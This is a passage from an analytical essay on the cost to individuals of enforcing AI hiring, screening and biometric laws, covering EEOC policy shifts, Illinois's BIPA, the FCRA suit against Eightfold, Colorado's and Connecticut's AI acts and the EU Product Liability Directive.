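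National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but employers' lawyers will cite it, and each claimant will have to pay someone to respond.

Evidence may also become harder to find. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the sex and race of their workforce each year, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). The agency argued that the data were unnecessary and that the requirement placed a substantial burden on employers. A group of former officials said that losing the reports would undermine the agency's ability to investigate charges, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind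 Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). The reports cover a company's workers, not its applicants, so they can't prove that a screening tool is biased, but they can help investigators decide where to look.

The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule of thumb, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that withdrawal could hurt employers too, because they would lose the guidelines' protection for properly validated tests while the statute stayed in force. In October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

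Other agencies have done the same. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission took a similar step in August. The commission argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

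The EEOC still sues employers. The law firm Littler (2026) estimates that the agency filed about 97 lawsuits over discrimination itself in the 2026 financial year, roughly the same as the year before. The iTutorGroup case, in which the agency alleged a deliberate age cut-off, could still fit its priorities. But when a hiring model has learned to favour one group without anybody intending it, the only evidence is usually statistical.

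Private lawyers may not fill the gap. Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends employers, observes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that claimants' lawyers have avoided large hiring cases in the past because they are expensive and the victims are hard to identify. The EEOC has removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website. It has also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, so claimants will have to hire their own. If an investigation had saved the rejected applicant in the earlier example $20,000 of her $60,000 in costs, her expected loss from suing would have been $28,000 instead of $48,000. Suing would still have been a bad bet, but an investigation can also lead to a negotiated settlement, which would have cost her nothing.

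State agencies can still investigate disparate impact for free, so an applicant's chance of getting an investigation now depends largely on where she lives and how well her state funds the work.

### Should only officials enforce AI laws?

Some lawyers argue that legislatures should let only the government enforce new AI laws. Goldberg and Hansen, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, make this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They argue that officials investigate before they sue, while private lawyers "sue first and ask questions later". An official can tell a careless developer from a malicious one, give a company time to fix an honest mistake, and publish a settlement that shows the rest of the industry what the law requires. California's attorney general said in 2021 that companies complied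 in 75% of cases after his office sent a notice to correct a privacy violation.

Consistency matters more when the law is vague. If a hundred claimants sue over "reasonable care" in different courts, companies may face contradictory rulings, and a lucky verdict for either side could shape the law. A single regulator can choose a suitable case to interpret the law, then apply that interpretation to everyone. Applicants would also benefit, because relying on a settled interpretation costs less.

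Goldberg and Hansen also worry about opportunistic lawsuits. One woman sued more than 600 hotels over the disability information on their websites without meaning to stay at any of them. After Illinois's highest court ruled in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing harm beyond the violation itself, the number of cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. They also cite a study that found average payouts of $506 to claimants and $11.5 million to their lawyers. This exaggerates the imbalance because it compares one person's share of a case with the lawyers' fee for the whole case. Still, when a company settles a baseless claim because defending it would cost more, the money it pays protects nobody.

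Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue under existing discrimination and consumer law, and they object to new rights to sue over breaches that harmed no one. But the new duties are mostly to notify, test and explain, and without an explanation, a person may be unable to show that she was injured. Goldberg and Hansen would also limit financial penalties to cases where someone used AI maliciously and it caused specific, identifiable harm. A company that never tested its hiring tool and unknowingly rejected hundreds of qualified people would then pay nothing to the state.

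The larger objection is that letting only officials enforce a law makes everyone's rights depend on one office's budget and politics. Colorado's first-year budget for enforcing its new AI law pays for less than half of one post. The discretion that lets officials ignore trivial breaches also lets an agency drop a whole class of serious ones. The EEOC did that within two weeks in September 2025, and workers, including Cross, kept a remedy only because Congress had also given them a right to sue.

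A change in political leadership can also help applicants. New York City's consumer agency has become more active under its new commissioner, and a later president could tell the EEOC to investigate disparate impact again. But a change at the EEOC would do little for people whose charges it has already closed. Cross's 90 days to sue Amazon ran out around the end of December 2025, and a new policy would not restart that period.

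## Are bright-line rules cheaper for individuals to enforce?

A more precise law does not necessarily give people the right to sue. Leah Cross could still sue Amazon after the EEOC closed her charge because Congress had given workers that right. New York City's audit law is more precise than the one she relied on, but it gives rejected applicants no new right to sue.

A right to sue is worth more if the law also provides statutory damages, a fixed sum per breach that a claimant receives without proving how much she lost. The table sorts some duties by whether they carry a right to sue and statutory damages.

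| | People can sue for a fixed sum | People can't |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duty | Illinois's rule that companies need written consent to scan a face or fingerprint | New York City's bias audit; Colorado's 2026 duty to describe a refusal within 30 days |
| Open-ended standard | The federal duty on background-check companies to follow "reasonable procedures" for accuracy | Colorado's 2024 duty of reasonable care |

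The GDPR falls between the columns, since people can sue under it but have to prove their damage.

Precision makes a case cheaper and easier to win, while a fixed sum makes winning worth more. In the earlier examples, the rejected applicant had a 0.8 chance of winning and $5,000 of costs under a rule, and a 0.4 chance and $60,000 of costs under a standard. Suppose now that she can prove a loss of only $240. With one-way fee shifting, her case is worth this much on average:

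| | Proven loss of $240 | Fixed sum of $1,000 | Fixed sum of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | −$808 | −$200 | +$3,000 |
| Standard | −$35,904 | −$35,600 | −$34,000 |

A fixed sum of $5,000 makes the claim under the rule worth bringing but hardly affects the claim under the standard, which would need an award of $90,000 to break even. Under the rule, $1,000 isn't quite enough for a person suing alone, because she would need a five in six chance of winning.

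### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left them unsure who would get their prints. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a signed release. A worker who clocks in with her thumbprint generally knows whether she signed a release, and her employer can check whether it has one, so neither needs an expert on how the scanner works.

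Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, a person can sue for $1,000 if a company broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. She can claim her actual loss instead if that is larger, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Few people sued at first, but cases were already increasing by 2019, when the state's highest court allowed a mother to sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, even though she had not shown that it harmed him in any other way. Many more people sued afterwards, including job applicants. In 2024 a federal judge let most of a suit go ahead against HireVue, whose video interview software had allegedly scanned applicants' faces without consent.

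Some well-known cases ended like this:

| Company | What it scanned | Settlement | Approximate payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Faces in users' photos | $650 million | $400 to each person who claimed |
| BNSF, a railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints at its yards | $75 million | $1,600, before lawyers' fees |
| White Castle, a restaurant chain | Workers' fingerprints | $9.4 million | $970, before lawyers' fees |

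These payments are larger than most in the European cases, and the claimants had far less to prove. But Facebook's users got about $400 each only because fewer than a quarter of the 6.9 million people covered filed a claim. If everyone had, each would have received about $80. The full settlement was about 9% of what Facebook would have owed at $1,000 a person.

The Facebook case also took about seven years, from the first suits in 2015 to the payments in 2022. Facebook argued that the law didn't cover scans made from photographs, that California law applied instead, and that nobody had suffered an injury. A clearly defined duty removes one argument from a lawsuit, but a company facing billions of dollars in damages can pay lawyers to find others.

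Texas has a consent rule similar to Illinois's, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Texas didn't bring its first case until 2022, more than a decade after passing the rule and two years after Facebook had agreed to settle in Illinois. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but none of it compensated users. The comparison is strong evidence that a private right of action leads to more cases and earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, since a $1.4 billion settlement deters companies too, and Texas may have found its case easier to bring after watching the Illinois one.

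### When every scan counted

BIPA sets a sum for each violation, but its text left unclear whether a worker who clocked in by fingerprint a thousand times without signing a form had suffered one violation or a thousand. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The majority noted that judges could award less and asked the legislature to reconsider.

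According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, companies had warned the court of "annihilative liability". Reginald Clay alleged that his employer, the Union Pacific railway, had taken about 1,500 scans of his fingerprints. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* calculates that he could have claimed $7.5 million, at $5,000 a scan.

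In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company scans that person in the same way. It also allowed people to sign the release electronically. On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois applied the limit to suits already under way when the amendment passed, which cut Clay's maximum recovery from $7.5 million to $5,000. The judges reasoned that the legislature had changed only the damages, not the duty, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). State courts can still disagree, because they have the final say on what an Illinois statute means.

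The amendment preserved most of what makes BIPA affordable to enforce. A claimant still only has to prove that a form was missing, and 10,000 workers with $1,000 claims can still bring a $10 million case. But someone suing alone over a negligent breach, like the applicant in the table, loses a little money on average.

A judge's freedom to award less may matter more to a worker. Vedder Price's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) argues that the ruling strengthens companies' case that the fixed sums are discretionary. A jury found that BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times, and the judge first awarded $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. He later ordered a new trial on the amount because he had treated the sum as automatic, and BNSF settled for a third of the original award. If judges regularly decide how much each worker deserves, the two sides will have to argue about harm, an expense that fixed sums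 are supposed to avoid.

### A 1970 law and a hiring score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which Carmen Arroyo sued CoreLogic over her son's file, also protects job applicants. An employer that wants a report on an applicant from a background-check company must tell her so in a document that contains nothing else, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights. If it wilfully skips these steps, she can sue for $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and may also get punitive damages and her lawyers' fees. If the employer was only negligent, she must prove what she lost.

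The act also requires a notice after a refusal, which Mikhail Arroyo's family never received. Federal courts have mostly read a 2003 amendment as barring individuals from suing over a missing notice. Although the duty is very precise, a person who doesn't get the notice generally has to rely on a regulator to enforce it.

Claimants can also lose the fixed sum because the wording is unclear. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a company hasn't acted wilfully if its misreading of the act was reasonable. The first person to sue over an unclear term can therefore persuade a court that the company broke the law and still not receive the $100. Claimants do much better when the wording is clear. In 2017 a federal appeals court found that an employer had wilfully broken the act by adding a liability waiver to its disclosure form, because the act plainly requires the form to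 contain only the disclosure.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to apply the act to AI. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large employers, in a California state court. Their lawyers include the non-profit group Towards Justice. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered personal data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

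According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report. If so, Eightfold and its customers should have told applicants about the score, asked permission and given them a chance to correct it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report broadly, as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, and is used to decide on credit, insurance or a job. A score predicting how well an applicant would do at work easily fits that description.

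The harder question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which the act defines as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants send them, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A lot depends on whether Eightfold added data from elsewhere, which would make it look much more like a background-check company than if it had analysed only the CVs that applicants submitted.

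The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in October 2024 that the act could cover scores like these, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The case has since moved to federal court, and in October 2026 *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as a test of whether the act applies.

Kistler and Bhaumik would avoid most of Arroyo's expenses. They don't have to show that the software favoured any group, so they don't need everyone else's results or an expert to retrain the model. If a million people had a valid claim, the minimum of $100 each would come to $100 million, which is enough to interest a law firm. But the definition of a reporting agency is unsettled, so even if the court decides that Eightfold is one, the company can argue that it had reasonable grounds to think otherwise and owes no fixed sum.

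Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports were sent to businesses to recover damages for that mistake. Applicants whose scores reached an employer seem more like the 1,853, though they would still have to explain how the score injured them.

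### Colorado before and after

Colorado replaced the best-known open-ended AI duty in the United States before it took effect. Legislators first postponed the 2024 act from February to June 2026. They introduced its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

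| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Biased results | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Left to existing discrimination law |
| Testing | Impact assessments and a risk management programme | No requirement |
| After a refusal | The main reasons for the decision | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
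| Enforced by | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Start date | Repealed before it began | 1 January 2027 |

The new act's precise duties concern information, and no precise rule about bias replaced the vague one. A company can therefore meet all of the new duties while using a tool that rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. The act does confirm that both developers and deployers can be liable under the older discrimination laws, and it voids contracts that make one of them cover the other's own discrimination.

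The 30-day duty is easy to check. The Colorado General Assembly requires the company to tell the person how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can then correct factual errors, but not scores, predictions or opinions. That would have helped Mikhail Arroyo, whose family needed eight months to learn that the problem was one shoplifting charge. It would have helped CK less, because a company can withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so, and unlike the GDPR, the act doesn't provide for a court or regulator to review them when the person objects.

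The attorney general is writing rules to make the vaguer parts of the act more definite. Crenshaw (2026) describes the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants much of the draft narrowed. Under the draft, a company would have to give a person her score or ranking on request, which New York City's law doesn't require. It would also have to name its data sources.

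The act applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, a question that New York left to employers. The draft presumes that the tool did if its output concerned the applicant, the person deciding had seen it, and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently looked at substantial information. Crenshaw objects that a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool for her own reasons. That is true, but those reasons are in the company's files or the recruiter's head, so the company can prove them much more cheaply than anyone else can disprove them.

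Human review remains the least definite part. An earlier draft, from August, listed factors for judging what is commercially reasonable. It presumed that a company should offer review when a refusal was severe, was irreversible and concerned a basic need, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. That presumption might help a person refused a flat but probably not most rejected job applicants.

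Despite this precision, an individual can only write to the attorney general. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. A company that failed to send a letter can fix that by sending it. The applicant then has the letter she asked for, but the flat is gone, and the company pays no penalty for waiting until somebody complained. The attorney general can skip the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, and the 60-day requirement expires in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

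A court order has also suspended enforcement. xAI challenged the 2024 act in April 2026, and a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between the company, the federal government and Colorado's attorney general to pause the case. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not investigate violations that occur before the fourteenth day after the court rules on that request.

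Suppose a landlord's software rejects a tenant on 10 January 2027 and no letter arrives by the deadline of 9 February. If the court rules on 1 April, the attorney general can act only on violations after 15 April, so nobody can enforce the duty to send the tenant that letter. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a page by the privacy campaign group EPIC, suggests that the rewrite of the law may have made some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant, because it removed many of the provisions the company objected to. If xAI drops the case or the parties agree to lift the order, enforcement could start sooner. The Federal Trade Commission has suggested that federal law may override even the new act.

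### Banning the practice

When a law bans a tool, a claimant only has to prove that the company used it, without arguing about how carefully. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, for example, forbids most private employers to ask applicants to take a lie detector test, and an applicant can sue for the job, lost wages and lawyers' fees. She doesn't have to show that the test was inaccurate or that it was worse for one group than another. Testing by private employers had been common, but it largely stopped after the law was passed.

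Employers turned instead to written honesty questionnaires, which the federal ban doesn't cover. Massachusetts has a broader ban that covers written examinations and any other device used to assess honesty. In 2023 an applicant used it to sue the pharmacy chain CVS over a video interview that software had analysed. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024, and the parties settled. The broader wording let the applicant challenge a technology that its drafters couldn't have foreseen, but it also led to a dispute over whether the software was a lie detector.

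Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that use it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A job applicant can complain about such software without proving that its reading of her emotions was wrong. She still has to find out that it analysed her face, and the Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

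Bans suit practices with few good uses. A ban on ranking CVs by computer would send applicants back to recruiters, who have biases too and are harder to test, and a ban on credit scoring could make loans more expensive for people with good records. A ban doesn't settle which uses of these tools are acceptable, so a legislature still has to decide that.

### Definitions and exemptions

Precise laws need definitions, and a company outside those definitions has no duties under the law. Employers in New York City could avoid an audit by giving a score slightly less weight, or by claiming to. BIPA exempts financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law. Students sued several Illinois universities over exam software that scanned their faces, and judges dismissed some of the suits because universities that administer student loans count as financial institutions under the federal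 law. Those cases ended before the students could prove that they had signed no release, which would have been easy.

These rulings are strong evidence that exemptions defeat good claims. The evidence that companies deliberately reorganize to avoid a precise law is much weaker, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer changed how it uses a score or never relied on it. Companies also try to avoid vague laws. Uber, for example, argued that its staff had made decisions that its software had made.

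There is good evidence that definitions become dated as technology changes. Illinois took 16 years to confirm that an electronic signature was enough for a release. Judges in the Eightfold case have to apply a 1970 definition to a machine-learning model. They may well find that it fits, because Congress wrote about "personal characteristics" and didn't list types of document. Drafters can make a definition last longer by making it broader, but the first person to apply it to something new, usually the claimant, pays for the argument about its meaning.

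### Harms nobody listed and breaches that hurt nobody

A precise rule covers only what its drafters anticipated. BIPA governs how a company obtains a face scan and what it does with the data, but not whether the scan identifies the right person. Someone who signs the consent form and then loses a job because the software confused her with a shoplifter has no claim under it. The law also lets employers make signing a condition of the job, so a company can comply by adding a form to its hiring paperwork. The gap is clear from the statute's text, but the number of people affected is unknown, since people without a claim have little reason to consult a lawyer.

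The opposite complaint is that precise laws reward people who weren't harmed. All three workers in the 2026 appeal sued over scanners used to clock in or enter the premises, and a worker who puts her finger on a time clock every morning knows that it reads her fingerprint. Critics of BIPA point to suits like these, and to the wide gap between lawyers' fees and the payments workers receive. The White Castle estimate shows that damages could far exceed any plausible injury. Damages under the law could have ruined a small employer that bought its time clock from a supplier and had never heard of BIPA.

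It is harder to say whether the workers lost anything. They can't replace a fingerprint the way they can replace a stolen bank card, and they may never be able to trace a fraud ten years from now to one employer's database. That is the usual argument for statutory damages, and it is a good one for biometric data. It is less convincing for a disclosure form with an extra paragraph, where the applicant knew about the background check and agreed to it. For a missing notice about an AI hiring tool, the strength of the argument falls between these two, because the applicant may have lost a chance to correct a mistake and can't know without the notice whether there was one.

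Companies may also withhold services. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in famous paintings, but left out Illinois and Texas. Users in Texas couldn't sue, so private lawsuits can't have been the only deterrent.

Illinois's cap removed the multiplication that produced the $17 billion estimate without requiring workers to prove anything more. Lawmakers who fear ruinous awards can therefore limit damages and keep the right to sue. Colorado's legislators had that option in May 2026, but they let only the attorney general enforce their 30-day deadline, even though tenants could easily check whether it had been met.

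## Can the law move the cost and keep the open-ended standard?

Legislators can leave a phrase like "reasonable care" as it is and change who pays for the dispute over what it means. Most of the tools for this are procedural, and each acts on part of the earlier formula for what a claim is worth:

expected value = p(D + sC) − C − (1 − p)L

As before, p is the claimant's chance of winning, D the damages, C her own costs, s the share of C she recovers if she wins, and L what she owes if she loses. Statutory damages raise D. The remaining tools mostly change the other terms, and some have little effect unless a legislature combines them.

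### One-way fee shifting

One-way fee shifting lets claimants recover all their legal costs if they win (s = 1) without owing the defendant's costs if they lose (L = 0). Even then, the rejected applicant needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even.

American courts have also let defendants avoid paying a claimant's legal fees by changing course or settling before judgment. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that a claimant whose suit prompts a voluntary change has not "prevailed", so the other side owes her no fees. A company sued over a missing explanation could send it a week before trial and leave her to pay her own lawyer. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), the court let defendants make a settlement offer conditional on the claimants giving up their fees. Clients have strong reason to accept such offers, and lawyers who expect them have reason to refuse similar cases.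 In 2007, Congress reversed the *Buckhannon* rule for people who sue for federal government records, and a legislature could do the same in an AI law.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU has changed the rules of evidence through the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It covers products that go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The preamble, in the version from the Council of the EU (2024), treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

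The directive keeps an open-ended standard. A product is defective if it falls short of "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or of the safety that EU or national law requires. A court weighs nine listed circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

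Suppose an app with a machine-learning model advises a diabetic woman to take too much insulin, and she ends up in hospital. Her claim would go like this:

1. She sues and gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the app's message and her hospital records.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records, and the judge can require it to present them in a form that is easy to understand.
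3. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.
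5. If she still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for example because the model is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof hard.
6. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fifth step matters most for machine learning, because national courts often demand a high degree of probability, while the directive's standard is only "likely". But "excessive difficulties" is another open-ended phrase, and the first claimants will have to pay to litigate its meaning.

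In the formula, disclosure lowers C and the presumptions raise p. Neither affects s or L, which depend on each country's rules about costs. Suppose disclosure would cut the rejected applicant's costs from $60,000 to $40,000 and a presumption would raise her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. As before, the last column assumes the company spends as much as she does.

| | Each side pays its own | One-way fee shifting | Loser pays both sides |
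|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −$48,000 | −$24,000 | −$60,000 |
| Disclosure only | −$28,000 | −$12,000 | −$36,000 |
| Presumption only | −$39,000 | +$3,000 | −$15,000 |
| Both | −$19,000 | +$9,000 | −$3,000 |

A presumption is worth more than disclosure where winners recover their costs, but less where they don't. Even with both, she is still slightly worse off on average under the loser-pays rule that most of Europe uses. Injury claims often exceed $30,000, so the insulin user would probably do better. No court has applied the new rules yet, and the European Commission's first evaluation isn't due until December 2030.

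The applicant can't use them anyway, because the directive only compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The Council's preamble states that discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. CK's refused phone contract, Mikhail Arroyo's refused flat and a rejected job application all fall outside it. Someone who became clinically depressed after hundreds of automated rejections might try to claim, but she would have to persuade a court that the ranking software was unsafe rather than unfair.

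### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these losses. It concerned claims under national laws that require the claimant to show fault, and the Commission gave discrimination by a recruitment tool as an example. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. A person could have asked a court for evidence about a high-risk system before suing, while she was still deciding whether the case was worth the money.

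It would have helped her less than the Product Liability Directive helps the insulin user, because she would still have had to prove that the company breached a duty of care. The presumption covered only the causal link between that breach and the system's output.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and published the formal notice that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). It cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, but that the proposal was already in trouble. A European Parliament committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

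Parliament argued about AI liability again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as covering certain aspects of liability. But fines under the AI Act go to the state, as the Socialist negotiator Brando Benifei has argued, and the Product Liability Directive excludes discrimination, so neither would compensate a rejected applicant. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay damages. The comparison suits the insulin app better than a hiring tool,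 because an applicant may never find out that anything went wrong.

### Making the company prove its case

A reversed burden of proof goes further than a presumption, because the company has to show that it obeyed the law without the claimant first showing that a breach was likely. According to the Council's preamble, the Product Liability Directive aims to avoid such a reversal. The GDPR comes closer to one. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Bulgaria's revenue agency, which people had sued after hackers leaked their data, had to prove that its security was appropriate.

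Under European discrimination law, a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged a pay system that workers couldn't understand. The Court of Justice held that if women showed that they earned less than men on average across a fairly large group of workers, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. The same reasoning suits a ranking model that the people it ranks can't understand.

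The initial facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same job in Germany and never got an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law didn't entitle her to learn whether the employer had hired anyone, or on what criteria, though a refusal to give any information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. Shifting the burden of proof therefore raises p for a claimant who already has statistics or a suspicious pattern, and does much less for everyone else. The AI Liability Directive's disclosure rules would have partly closed this gap.

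A December 2020 court ruling in Bologna showed that shifting the burden of proof can help people challenge an algorithm. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by reliability, and riders who failed to cancel a shift in time lost priority whatever the reason, even illness or a strike. Three unions sued. Deliveroo didn't explain in detail how the ranking worked, and the court found discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000. Riders could see the rule about late cancellations, so the unions could make their initial case much more easily than applicants facing a hidden score could.

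### Connecticut and the algorithm as a defence

Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence, but the change is smaller than it sounds. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the use of automated employment technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint against an employer. The provision took effect on 1 October 2026.

In 2017 Carmen Arroyo's landlord defended rejecting her son by saying that it trusted the screening results it paid for. An employer could not use that defence for a hiring tool today, and probably couldn't have before either. The company in *Griggs* used commercial aptitude tests as well as a diploma requirement, and lost.

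The provision doesn't shift the burden of proof. The applicant must still show discrimination, and the employer can still argue that the tool measures something the job requires. The provision applies to employers, and the neighbouring paragraph on employment agencies has no equivalent. It removes a weak argument that the applicant's lawyer would otherwise have to answer, which slightly lowers C in the formula.

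The next sentence of the provision may matter more. It lets the commission or court consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. California's civil rights rules go further by also treating a lack of testing as relevant evidence. The audit company BABL AI, which would benefit from more testing, reads the two states' rules the same way, but Connecticut's text mentions only evidence of testing. The provision can move p in either direction, because careful testing strengthens the employer's case, while evidence that the employer found a problem and ignored it helps the applicant.

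From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also give applicants written notice of a tool's name, purpose and data sources before the tool contributes substantially to a decision. Only the attorney general can enforce that duty. Colorado made the same choice earlier, although Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) describes the Connecticut act as less broad overall.

### Liability for developers

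Under the Product Liability Directive, the insulin user can claim her full loss from the app's maker or from the company that supplied a defective model inside it, and leave them to divide the cost. If neither is based in the EU, she can claim from an importer or the maker's authorised representative. This lowers C because she can sue the company that has the evidence without first finding out which one was to blame. Being able to sue a supplier also makes larger group cases possible, such as Derek Mobley's against Workday.

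Joint liability would have changed Arroyo's case against CoreLogic, where the whole dispute depended on whether the landlord or the vendor had made the decision. The directive gives a component maker a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A similar rule for housing might have protected CoreLogic, since the landlord chose the settings, but CoreLogic would have had to prove that defence.

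American legislators have considered the same idea for hiring. A committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) on a separate bill, SB 435, describes language that would make developers and deployers jointly liable for violations. The act Connecticut adopted instead requires developers to give employers the information they need for their notices. Vendors object that they can't see how each customer uses a tool. That is a fair reason to let a vendor prove that the customer caused the problem, but a weak reason to make an applicant work out which company did.

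### Liability without proof that the tool made the difference

In an earlier example, about 300 of 7,300 rejected Black applicants missed out on an interview because of a biased hiring tool, and nobody could tell which 300. A legislature could let all 7,300 claim once a court has found the tool unlawful. Then p would no longer depend on proving individual causation, and each person's own costs would fall, in exchange for a smaller D.

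European law already does this for some job applicants. Nils Draehmpaehl applied for a post that a German company had advertised only to women. In 1997 the Court of Justice held in his case that an applicant who suffers discrimination is entitled to compensation even if a better-qualified person would have got the job anyway. Countries may limit the award to three months' pay in that situation, but the employer has to prove that the applicant would not have got the job. Germany still has such a limit. An award of three months' pay can make one person's claim worth bringing.

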